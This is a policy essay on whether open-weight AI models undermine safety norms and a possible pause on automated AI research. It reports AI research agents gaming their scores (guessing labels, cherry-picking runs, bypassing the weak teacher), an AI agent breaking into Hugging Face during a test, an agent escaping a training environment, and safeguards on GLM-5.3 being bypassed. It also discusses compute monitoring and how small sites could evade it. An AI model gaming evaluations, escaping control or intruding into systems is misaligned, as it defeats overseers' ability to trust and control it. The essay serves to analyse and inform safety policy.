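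The norm that websites should encrypt their traffic has done far better. In late 2015, a nonprofit called Let's Encrypt began giving away the certificates that sites need to do this. The share of pages loaded by Firefox users that were encrypted rose from around 40 per cent then to around 80 per cent four years later. Browser makers helped by warning visitors about unencrypted sites, and almost every visitor used one of a few browsers.

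Governments can still put pressure on a company that runs an encrypted service. After a secret British order in early 2025, Apple withdrew its strongest protection for backups from customers in Britain. Nobody could force the withdrawal of PGP in this way, and its successors are still free to download in 2026. The spread of strong encryption has probably protected many more people than it has endangered, so the norm's failure was fortunate in this case, but this is weak evidence about whether the next failure would be fortunate too.

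### Finding software flaws

Anyone with a computer can look for flaws in other people's software, and the number of flaws added to the public catalogue each year grew from about 8,000 in 2014 to about 40,000 in 2024. Under the main norm, which security researchers developed themselves, someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details after a fixed period, whether or not the maker has fixed it. After 2014, Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws, made 90 days the usual period.

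The threat of publication gives companies a strong reason to act. Project Zero reported 376 flaws under its deadline from 2019 to 2021, and the makers fixed 93 per cent of them. The average fix took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 days in 2018. People who find flaws also benefit from public credit, sometimes a cash reward, and often a promise that the company won't sue.

These figures cover only reported flaws. People who find flaws can also sell them to governments or criminals, and nobody knows how many do. In the best-known breach of the norm of reporting flaws, the US National Security Agency kept a Windows flaw secret for years, until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the agency's attack program and published it in April 2017. A month later, criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which infected more than 200,000 computers. Microsoft had issued a fix two months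 before the attack, but many owners had not installed it.

AI has since strained the norm. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their cash rewards after a flood of worthless AI-written reports. AI that finds real flaws quickly may be a more serious problem now that anyone can download GLM-5.3, because a stranger's model could find a flaw long before the 90 days allowed for fixing it are up.

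### Why some norms held

Four things could each help a norm hold: a supplier or service that everyone uses, an easy way to comply, self-interest, and a credible penalty. The table shows which of these each norm had.

| Norm | Shared supplier or service | Cheap to keep | Self-interest | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA rules | The NIH, as funder | More so over time | Avoiding legislation | Lost grants | Held |
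| Voluntary DNA screening | About 200 suppliers | Partly | Weak | None | Patchy |
| Drone registration | None | Yes | Weak | Fines | Unclear |
| DJI's flight limits | DJI | Yes | Faded | None | Held until DJI dropped them |
| Encryption export limits | None for free software | No | None | Prison | Failed |
| Encrypted websites | A few browsers | Yes | Strong | Browser warnings | Held |
| Fixing reported flaws in 90 days | The software's maker | Varies | Strong | Publicity | Mostly held |

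Limits on encryption failed despite harsh penalties because the government could not find or stop the people copying PGP. Free software alone was not enough for DNA screening, because suppliers still had to check customers and got no reward for doing so. A shared supplier helped norms the most, but only for as long as that supplier wanted to help. The most durable norms were enforced at a point nearly everyone had to pass through, by people who had a reason to keep enforcing them.

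Seven norms are too few to prove a rule, and they differ in many other ways. The results also measure whether people kept a norm, not whether it prevented harm. For example, nobody has built a bioweapon from synthetic DNA, but that may be because it is difficult, regardless of what suppliers do.

### The points through which open weights pass

Open weights also pass through other people's hands, at least at first:

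| Point | What it can control | How a downloaded copy escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Developers able to train large models | Whether to publish, and what to remove from the training data | The developer can't recall copies |
| Model hubs such as Hugging Face | Who can download, and which altered versions to list | Holders can pass files to one another directly |
| Cloud companies and model hosts | Who can rent chips or buy access to a hosted model | The holder can buy chips or use a host in another country |
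| Chip sellers | Who can buy new chips | Chips already sold will run any model that fits |

A gene synthesis company can refuse the next order and tighten its screening every year, but an open-weight developer decides only once whether to release each model to everyone. Hosting hubs have even less control because weights can spread without them, as LLaMA's did in 2023 through a link on a forum.

Cloud companies and hosts have the most lasting influence, because a model needs chips every time it runs. Few people could afford the chips needed to run Kimi K3.1 Pro, so most small users would have to rent them. But it is hard for a cloud company to tell what its customers are doing. IFP compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other points where someone might stop a biological attack, and preferred DNA partly because an order shows what the customer wants to make, while an order for pipettes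 shows almost nothing. Renting chips is more like ordering pipettes, because a cloud company can see that a customer has rented 400 chips for a month, but an unsupervised self-improvement run might look much like ordinary model training. A host that runs the model for customers could read the agents' requests, unless the customer rented bare chips elsewhere and installed a private copy.

The people at these points also have little reason to refuse anyone. Cloud companies and chip sellers earn more when customers do more research, and hubs want more models. DJI gave up its limits even though they cost it few sales, whereas a cloud company would have to turn away a customer worth millions of dollars to prevent a harm that would mostly fall on others. It would probably behave differently if it were liable for that harm, as gene synthesis companies in 2004 feared they might be.

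The scale of an activity also affects whether safety norms hold. A few dozen organisations could probably afford a full research programme, fewer than the number of people who met at Asilomar. They have investors, premises and large chip orders, so others could identify them, although no single funder has as much influence over them as the NIH had over biologists. Removing a model's safeguards is more like copying PGP, because people need little or nothing from anyone who might object.

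### Where the comparisons fail

Gene synthesis and drone companies sell physical products, so they get another chance to enforce a rule each time a customer buys more. A researcher who needs more DNA has to order it again or own a machine that makes it, and a drone that crashes has to be replaced. Model weights don't wear out, and a perfect copy costs almost nothing, so developers don't get these repeated chances. PGP could also be copied almost for free, and control failed most completely there.

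A copied model is much harder to repair than ordinary software. Epstein and colleagues report that in October 2025, researchers from Microsoft and several other organisations showed that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that some DNA screening tools missed them. The researchers then helped develop a patch, and the improved software flagged 97 per cent of the harmful orders. Suppliers could install the patch and screen orders with it because customers still had to buy DNA from them. A developer that finds a similar weakness in a published model cannot install a fix on the copies other people have downloaded.

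The greatest difference is how fast the technology improves. The materials for a poliovirus became about 300 times cheaper in 24 years, so their cost halved roughly every three years. That is fast, but it left time in which norms could develop. American biologists needed two years to get from Berg's letter to the NIH guidelines, even with few practitioners, a willing funder and wide agreement that the matter was urgent. DNA screening took 17 years to get from the industry's protocol to the November 2026 policy, which won't be fully in force until October 2027.

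Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. If that continued for the two years the biologists needed, models could complete tasks about 20 times as long. A norm written for the first research-capable open model would then apply to systems very different from that model.

Research-capable models could make this worse because, unlike drones or PGP, they would speed up their own improvement. Someone with a research model could use it to look for cheaper training methods, and each one it found would let more people train strong models themselves. People would then no longer have to go through the few developers who can train such models today.

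## What defenders and safety researchers gain from open weights

Published weights help safety researchers and people who defend computer systems, because outsiders can examine the model's inner workings, retrain it, and keep using it whatever its developer decides. Attackers get the same model on the same day, so whether the release favors defenders or attackers depends partly on what defenders get done beforehand.

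### Research that needs the weights

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned open models such as GPT-2, Llama and Mistral. In 258 of them, researchers used a model in a way that required its weights. The review also covered 137 papers that used closed models, and almost all of those relied on prompting alone.

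| Use | Needs weights? |
|---|---|
| Prompting (sending inputs and studying the answers) | No |
| Fine-tuning for a task or field | Mostly |
| Examining a model's internals | Mostly |
| Continued pretraining, to add general knowledge | Yes |
| Compression, to make a model cheaper to run | Yes |
| Combining models | Yes |
| Modifying a model | Yes |
| Testing hardware | Yes |

Companies could allow more of these uses through their services, but they would risk exposing trade secrets, so the access they sell is narrow. Miller and colleagues classified what researchers did with a model, not why they did it. Their study is therefore good evidence that open weights make more kinds of research possible, but it doesn't show how much of that research was about safety, and some of it, such as compression, mostly saves money.

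Interpretability research, the study of how models reach their answers, is the clearest case of safety work that needs weights. As a model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. Researchers record these numbers, look for patterns that match something meaningful, such as whether a statement is true, and then change the numbers to see if the answer changes. Customers of a closed service usually can't do this because they see only the answer.

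In retraining studies, researchers test how further training changes a model's behaviour. They might train a model to be honest, then train it on unrelated tasks and check whether it is still honest. This requires control over the training data and method, and a company's fine-tuning service typically offers little of it.

Independent replication requires a model that stays the same. When a company withdraws a closed model, nobody outside the company can repeat the experiments that used it. With downloaded weights, another team can run the same model ten years later.

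### An automated alignment experiment

Open models can also be the test subjects for automated safety research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one is available to label its training data. People will face this problem when they supervise models more capable than themselves. The weak teacher and strong student were small open-weight Qwen models, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters.

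The main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The score measures how much of the gap between teacher and student a method closes:

score = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

Here the best accuracy is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher were right 60 per cent of the time and the best accuracy were 80 per cent, a student that reached 75 per cent would score 0.75.

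Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after another five days and a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000. Each agent worked separately but shared its findings and code with the others. They made faster progress when the researchers gave each one a different direction to explore. Without that, most soon settled on the same few approaches.

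The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some worked out correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether their score rose. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. On a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, so they didn't need the weak teacher.

The score of 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could submit answers as often as they liked and tune their methods to the test. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data that the agents had not used to develop it, though another method failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, within the margin of error.

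In a follow-up, Anthropic had Claude look for fixes to ten alignment failures, including deception and flattery. Claude's fixes closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. On deception, its methods closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced researchers averaged 20 per cent. The comparison was not fair, because the researchers had up to eight hours each and could not test and revise their ideas. The gap between the best human proposal and Claude's best was also much smaller than the gap between the averages. A monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

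### Whether outsiders could repeat it

Defenders and safety researchers could repeat most of this work, because Anthropic has published the code for both experiments and anyone can download the Qwen models. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only closed part of the first experiment, and an open model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro could probably replace it now. A model's weak judgement about what to study would matter less here, because people supplied the question, the measure of success and the starting directions.

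A university department could afford this. An agent running Kimi K3.1 Pro costs roughly $60 to $207 a day, so 800 hours would cost about $2,000 to $6,900, plus the chips needed to train the small models.

An open agent would also be easier to check for cheating. Anthropic's monitor relied on Claude's written reasoning, where its bad intentions still tend to appear. Anyone running an open model can read all of its reasoning, while OpenAI's customers see only summaries.

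Outsiders could not repeat the tests on Anthropic's own models. In the most impressive of these, Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But researchers with access to eight B200 chips could try the methods on Kimi K3.1 Pro. That would help to show whether methods found on small models work on large ones, which the first experiment left open.

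### How Hugging Face investigated its attacker

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset, stole passwords and other credentials, and spread through several of the company's internal systems over a weekend. According to ORF Middle East, OpenAI later disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one, had done this during an internal test.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to analyze a record of more than 17,000 actions by an attacker. It first tried leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the record was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model locally also meant that it didn't have to send the stolen credentials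 in the record to an outside company.

Hugging Face distributes open models, so it has a stake in this story, but its account is careful. The company says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on closed models, and it advises defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines.

Closed labs could solve part of the problem by approving defenders in advance. Anthropic already has a programme that lifts some safeguards for security professionals. ORF Middle East objects that approved lists cover only a few hundred organisations and can't anticipate who will be attacked next. Longer lists would help, but a company under attack would still have to send its secrets to someone else. Open weights are better in such an emergency, provided the victim has the hardware to run the model. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models, so a defender doesn't always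 need the strongest model.

### The lag as preparation time

If closed models learn to find and exploit software flaws first, their developers can help defenders fix those flaws before anyone can download a model with the same skill. UK AISI calls the lag between closed and open models a "preparation time" for this reason.

In Interconnects, Lambert says he thinks the world is safest when controlled access to the best models comes several months before open weights, a gap he calls a "natural buffer". But he warns that three, six or nine months are all very short, and that strict rules on open models could lull people into thinking they no longer need to prepare. In July 2026, he thought that even an open release of Claude Mythos would have done relatively little harm.

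Scott Alexander applies the idea to AI that escapes human control, writing in Astral Codex Ten that if closed models are aligned and open ones are dangerous, the closed models will have about six months "to warn us, prepare for the danger, and chart a strategy". He expects defenders to keep the advantage after that. This is one reason he is willing to wait and see what open models do before supporting a ban.

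Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026, is the largest test of the idea so far. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software in the first month or so. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu held back the weights for two weeks of safety work and gave selected security partners early access. An open developer can therefore also give defenders a little time to prepare. EconoTimes dated the release of the weights to October, but other accounts suggest late August. If Zhipu kept to its schedule, defenders had 143 days between the start of Glasswing and the release.

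By comparison, Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. If a fix comes before the usual 90-day deadline, the finder gives users about 45 more days to update before publishing details. The table shows when defenders had to report a flaw for users to be safe by 28 August.

| Time to fix | Time for users to update | Total | Latest safe report date |
|---|---|---|---|
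| 2 weeks | 1 week | 21 days | 7 August |
| 2 weeks | 45 days | 59 days | 30 June |
| 90 days | 45 days | 135 days | 15 April |

A lag of nearly five months is long enough for a flaw that is reported early and fixed quickly, but barely long enough if the developer takes the full 90 days. The two-week average is also optimistic because it includes only flaws that had already been fixed. By 22 May, open-source developers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

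### The backlog of fixes

The number of people available to write fixes may matter more than the length of the lag. In May, Anthropic had another 827 confirmed serious flaws waiting to be reported, and some maintainers of open-source projects had asked it to slow down.

The backlog has grown since. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public list in November. The list contained 37,966 findings, of which 217 were marked as fixed. It had gained almost 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

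These figures make Glasswing look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the list covers only open-source projects, so it omits flaws that Microsoft or Cisco found and quietly fixed in their own products. Anthropic also says that some open-source fixes appear without an announcement. But outsiders can't check how many such fixes there are. Schneier (2026) complained in June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that the company was asking people to trust it without releasing the details.

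Even allowing for fixes missing from the data, another two months of lag between closed and open-weight models would have helped many open-source projects little at the rate they were fixing bugs. Help with checking reports and writing fixes would do more. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

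Open models could make this kind of help cheaper. UK AISI put the cost per hacking task at $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, counting only tasks that both models solved every time. The saving would help volunteer maintainers with no budget, but it would also help criminals.

### Attacks on flaws that already have a fix

Another weakness of preparation time is that a published fix can show attackers where the flaw is. For open-source software, the corrected code often becomes public days before users receive it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update slowly. Keeping the reports private helps less if a model can work out the flaw from the fix.

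In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 for Epoch AI. Using only information available when each version came out, the model produced a working attack on each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. The model had up to 48 hours per attack and needed as little as 12. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

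Developing the experiment cost more than $100,000, so a beginner could not have done the same for $1,000. The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it. Similar attempts on Google Chrome cost about another $100,000 and failed. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

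Closed models could build attacks from software fixes before open-weight models could. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built 8 working attacks from 18 Firefox fixes. GLM-5.3 made a similar ability available to anyone who could pay for the computing. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards at least 64 per cent of the time.

A longer lag delays attackers from getting this ability, but once they have it, defenders must get every published fix to users before attackers can exploit the flaw. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days. Epoch AI advises keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and then shipping them faster, which would help no matter how far behind open models were.

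*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports Lambert's observation that by early October, more than a month after the model's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. In Anthropic's tests, the model had built attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Lambert's July prediction has held up so far, but a month is a short time, and victims often can't tell which model attacked them. Hugging Face couldn't identify the model used against it when it published its account.

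### Why biology has no equivalent of a patch

Software is unusually easy to repair. A developer writes a fix once, and millions of computers can install identical copies within days. Protecting people from a new disease takes much longer. Researchers have to know which pathogen to prepare for, and vaccines are slow to test, make and distribute. Covid-19 vaccines were developed exceptionally fast, but the first mass vaccinations still began about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which is longer than open models usually take to catch up with closed ones.

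Finding a danger early also helps less in biology than in software. When Mythos Preview finds a flaw in Firefox, Mozilla can fix it. If a closed model discovered how to make a virus more dangerous, nobody could fix the weakness in the human body that the virus exploits, and a detailed public warning could help someone build the virus. The nearest equivalents to a software fix are general defences such as ventilation, stockpiles of protective equipment and DNA screening. But screening blocks only one way of obtaining a pathogen and does nothing once people are infected.

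Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, is less worried than many people that open models will help terrorists carry out biological attacks. He notes that, on Wikipedia's list, the median bioterrorist attack by people outside governments killed no one, and that familiar agents such as anthrax are hard to use on a large scale. He expects AI to make attacks slightly deadlier before it makes them much deadlier, so a small attack would prompt governments to ban open models before a much worse one. He admits that attacks are so rare that AI might improve enormously between one attempt and the next.

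A more serious problem with his argument is that a model capable of helping with a major attack might already be public when the first small attack happens, and a ban could not recall it. For biology, the best use of the lag is therefore to test closed models for dangerous abilities and keep those abilities out of the open models that follow.

### Safety and capability research with the same model

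A model that can do research could work on making AI safer or more powerful, and the method can be nearly the same for both. Wen and colleagues' agents changed how a model was trained, measured the result and built on what worked. AutoResearch uses the same cycle to make a model better at predicting text.

Capability research suits this cycle better than safety research does, because prediction error, speed and benchmark scores are easy to measure. Wen and colleagues think the main obstacle to automating alignment research is designing tests that agents can work towards without cheating. False results in capability research also tend to be discovered when the model performs badly, whereas one in safety research could go unnoticed until the failure it was supposed to prevent happens.

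Companies also have more financial incentive to do capability research than safety research, because they keep much of the profit from a stronger model, while other people get most of the benefit from the safety research they publish. The few dozen organisations that could afford a full automated research programme would mostly be companies and governments looking for an advantage, and they would do far more research than all the universities combined.

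The best argument for releasing weights is that leading labs would have automated researchers anyway, so release mainly gives them to outsiders as well. An outsider with few chips can contribute little to frontier training but can run a useful safety experiment for $18,000. Academics took part in nearly 90 per cent of the studies that Miller and colleagues found to need access to model weights. Outsiders with no product to sell can also check a lab's safety claims.

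But much of this work doesn't need the weights of a research-capable model. The first alignment experiment used a closed model to do research on small open ones. A university could do the same with paid access to a closed research model and the weights of older models. Publishing the research model's weights would also let outsiders study its internals, for example to find out whether it sabotages safety work. They could keep using it even if the company restricted its service, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

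Safety findings could also reach open models without the best model's weights being released. The method that Claude Sonnet 5 found for Opus 4.8 consisted of just over 2,000 training examples, built from simple templates or public datasets. A closed lab could give a training set like this to Moonshot or Zhipu during the lag between closed and open models, to use before they release their next model. But Anthropic has not tested whether the improvement survives a lot of further reinforcement learning, and anyone with the weights could deliberately train it away.

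Publishing the weights of models that can do AI research would probably add much more to capability research than to safety research. Safety research could still grow faster in percentage terms, because there is so little of it now. The case for publishing would become stronger if closed labs stopped selling outsiders access to their research models, since most safety researchers could then use such models only through open weights.

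## Whether a pause could hold once research-capable weights are public

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated research might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means limiting the speed of automated AI research, and can include pausing it.

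Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories want the option to slow down but did not ask anyone to use it yet. They included almost 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff and about 3 per cent of OpenAI's, and both companies endorsed the letter. It had 1,324 signatories when Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August.

The letter does not mention open weights. Astral Codex Ten lists OpenAI among the companies that supported that month's other big AI letter, which favoured open models. A company can support both letters without contradiction as long as open models cannot automate AI research. Once they can, freely publishing their weights would undermine any agreement on how fast that research should go.

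### The Institute for Progress proposals

Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, made the idea more concrete for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. They find the word "pacing" vague and propose a conditional version:

1. The government works out in advance which kinds of automated research would pose severe risks, and sets thresholds for them.
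2. If research passes a threshold, the government encourages labs to move chips and staff into safety work, or into spreading the benefits of AI that already exists.

Possible thresholds include an AI system finding an efficient attack on widely used encryption, or a certain amount of harm from models acting against their developers' wishes. Research under this plan could still go much faster than it does today. None of the 23 recommendations would restrict the publication of weights or slow research now. They would mostly fund testing, ways to check that labs keep agreements, and better defences.

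Fist and colleagues want policies to target irreversible harms and to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI abilities. These aims conflict once a lab has a research-capable model, because the ability to do research then already exists, and publishing the weights would spread it irreversibly.

### Altman and Brockman's limits, and Kaplan's reply

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman said that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most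 capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment.

Their suggested yardstick comes from OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that labs should compare models by how well they predict text. A model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and

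perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI measures loss on private code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems. Those losses correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1. A perplexity of 2.7 means that GPT-3.5's average uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to a choice between 2.7 equally likely tokens.

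Perplexity has an advantage over counting training compute, because a count would miss gains from using compute more efficiently. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from those gains, according to a METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own losses and offered to work on shared measures, but he thinks loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. Loss describes a model after pretraining, before reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, yet Anthropic's internal capabilities index gives them 127 and 142.5 points. Kaplan warns that a cap on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.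 Each lab also tests on its own code, so their scores are not comparable.

His objection matters even more for open weights. GPT-4o and o1 differ by 15.5 points, while open models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points on Epoch AI's version of the index in 2026. Anyone with enough chips could therefore greatly improve a published base model that is under the limit without changing its pretraining loss. For example, a limit on loss that allowed Kimi K3 would probably also have allowed the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro.

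### If only the leaders stop

Suppose the leading labs cross the threshold, work at ten times the old pace for two months and then stop, 20 months of old-pace progress past the threshold. Open developers have not agreed to stop. If the holding time is three months and the public lag is four, open weights reach the threshold in month seven, and open developers can then use their own model to speed up. At tenfold speed, they cover the 20 months of progress in two months and catch up in month nine. At fivefold speed, which is more likely for developers with fewer chips, they catch up in month eleven.

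The leaders could also slow down without stopping. The table shows how long after month two they would stay ahead.

| Leaders' speed after month two | Followers reach tenfold speed | Followers reach fivefold speed |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 7 months | 9 months |
| Double the old pace | 9 months | 15 months |

If followers eventually work as fast as the leaders did, they will catch up seven months after the leaders stop completely, whenever that stop begins. The leaders must then resume work or accept parity with every organisation that can afford a full research programme. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same pressure among the closed labs, none of which can slow down alone without losing ground to the others.

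Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if labs used it for alignment research. Only one of the four cases above provides a year. This suggests that the American labs could not get the time he wants by themselves, unless the lag grows or open developers speed up much less than the labs do. It doesn't refute his plan, because he rejects a complete halt and hopes eventually to include China.

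Followers might take longer than the table suggests, because a leader that pauses gives them no new methods to copy or outputs to train on. Governments could lengthen the lag too. Fist and colleagues recommend tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, and help for companies in defending against distillation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills on chip controls that Amodei supports. In this example, each month that such measures add to the lag extends the possible pause by at least a month.

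Theft would have the opposite effect. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed its next training run mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights.

A low first limit under Altman and Brockman's plan, which would require the leaders to stop before the threshold, is much safer if open developers accept it too. If they don't, they could pass the limit and cross the threshold first. The world's first research-capable model might then be one that anyone could download, and no closed lab would have had months to study a similar system beforehand.

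*An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026) proposes slowing the race by the opposite method, a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. This would reduce the profit from each new model, as open weights already do. But the law would exempt internal models, so a lab that had automated its research could keep its best model to itself and continue, and it would lose much of its reason to release anything.

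### If new releases stop too

An agreement could also ban publishing the weights of research-capable models. In the example above, the ban would have to take effect before month seven, because a later one would leave the first model in circulation permanently. An earlier ban would keep such weights from the public only if nobody broke it and nobody stole or leaked a copy.

Anyone holding the weights could keep using the model for research during a pause. Under one assumption about how much parallel research is wasted, a holder with 1 per cent of a lab's research effort progresses at a tenth of the lab's pace. If automated research normally lets the lab work at ten times the pace before automation, the holder works at about the pace before automation. During a one-year pause in which the labs made no progress, the holder could make about a year's progress at that earlier pace.

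The late ban would still do some good, because without it one holder's improvements could reach thousands of others as soon as they were published. Under the ban, most people would keep the version from month seven, and only holders with plenty of chips would get much further. The ban would be hard to enforce against anonymous publishers, but an improved model this large would need hosts before many people could use it.

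### If governments control large amounts of compute

Under this design, holders would keep their weights but need permission to use more than a certain number of chips. Suppose the limit were 400 H100s, roughly enough to run a thousand agents at the level of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A holder could still remove safeguards, write software and test small changes to training methods, but training a new base model the size of K3.1 Pro would take far too long.

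How much research this limit would prevent depends on how well clever work on small experiments can replace large ones, which economists have not settled. If it can replace them easily, a few hundred chips could still produce important discoveries. The limit would also have to count chips that people pool over the internet. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed only eight B200s, so each would have been far below the limit.

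### Release tests and tiered release

Release tests apply to models whose weights are not yet public. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 just before Moonshot published its weights, which shows that outsiders can examine a Chinese model before its release, but neither institute had the power to stop it. There is also no agreed way to measure a model's research ability, and people might later bring out abilities that a test had missed.

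In a tiered release, selected partners get a model before everyone else. Project Glasswing worked this way, and Fist and colleagues mention a US government programme with 30 days of early access. Zhipu did the same on a smaller scale with GLM-5.3. For open weights, the tiers end with publication, so they give defenders some time but don't make publication any less irreversible.

### Training-compute thresholds

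Rules that apply above a certain amount of training compute reach developers of large new models. China's draft export controls use 10²⁶ operations, as does California's SB 53. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, and training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. Its pretraining would therefore have reached 10²⁶ only with about

10²⁶ / (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 160 trillion tokens

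That is around ten times as much text as Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, but the best open model of the summer could well have been below the threshold.

Inference scaling weakens these thresholds further. If a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations can match a larger one by using more compute on each problem, it can be as capable while staying below the training threshold. Someone who downloads weights and runs a thousand agents does no training, so the thresholds don't apply to them. Governments could lower the thresholds, but they would then regulate many harmless models and still not cover people who only run models.

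### Chip and cloud monitoring

Monitoring has the best chance of reaching people who already hold the weights, because they need chips every time they use them. Fist and colleagues describe four ways for labs or countries to check one another's data centres without seeing private work:

- **Power meters.** Training usually causes large, coordinated peaks in electricity use, while inference draws power more evenly.
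- **Chip features.** Secure parts of a chip could report what kind of program it is running.
- **Spot checks.** An inspector reruns a small sample of the work and compares the results.
- **AI inspectors.** A trusted AI system looks at confidential data, reports only whether the operator kept the agreement, and then has its memory wiped.

None of these is ready, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on them. Fist and colleagues want a consortium of government and industry to develop them, partly through contests in which teams with small clusters try to cheat on practice agreements. One practice rule would forbid running a particular set of weights or a close variation of it. A version of that rule could cover a published research model, but an inspector would have to decide how much fine-tuning makes it a different model.

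A rule that allowed inference and banned large training runs would be easier to check with power meters. But running automated researchers is inference, so anyone with the weights could still run as many as they liked, and the rule would stop only the largest experiments.

The main limitation of monitoring is that small sites are harder to detect. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 400 H100s need a little over half a megawatt, about as much electricity as several hundred American homes. Fist and colleagues suggest that intelligence agencies look for unreported foreign data centres with satellites, infrared sensors and records of chip sales. Those methods could find a site with 100,000 chips but would probably miss many sites with 400. Monitoring would therefore cover the few dozen holders who could run a full research programme much more reliably than the hundreds or thousands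 who could run a thousand agents.

### Limits on Chinese models

The US government could also restrict domestic use of Chinese open-weight models. For example, it might bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and support American open models as replacements.

These limits would apply to contractors and operators of important systems, not to start-ups doing private research or anyone outside the United States. They might make Chinese developers a little less eager to publish, since those developers publish partly to win American users. But more American open models would mean more developers who could publish a research-capable one. Such a policy makes some sense as a way to reduce dependence on China, but it would do very little to help a pause hold.

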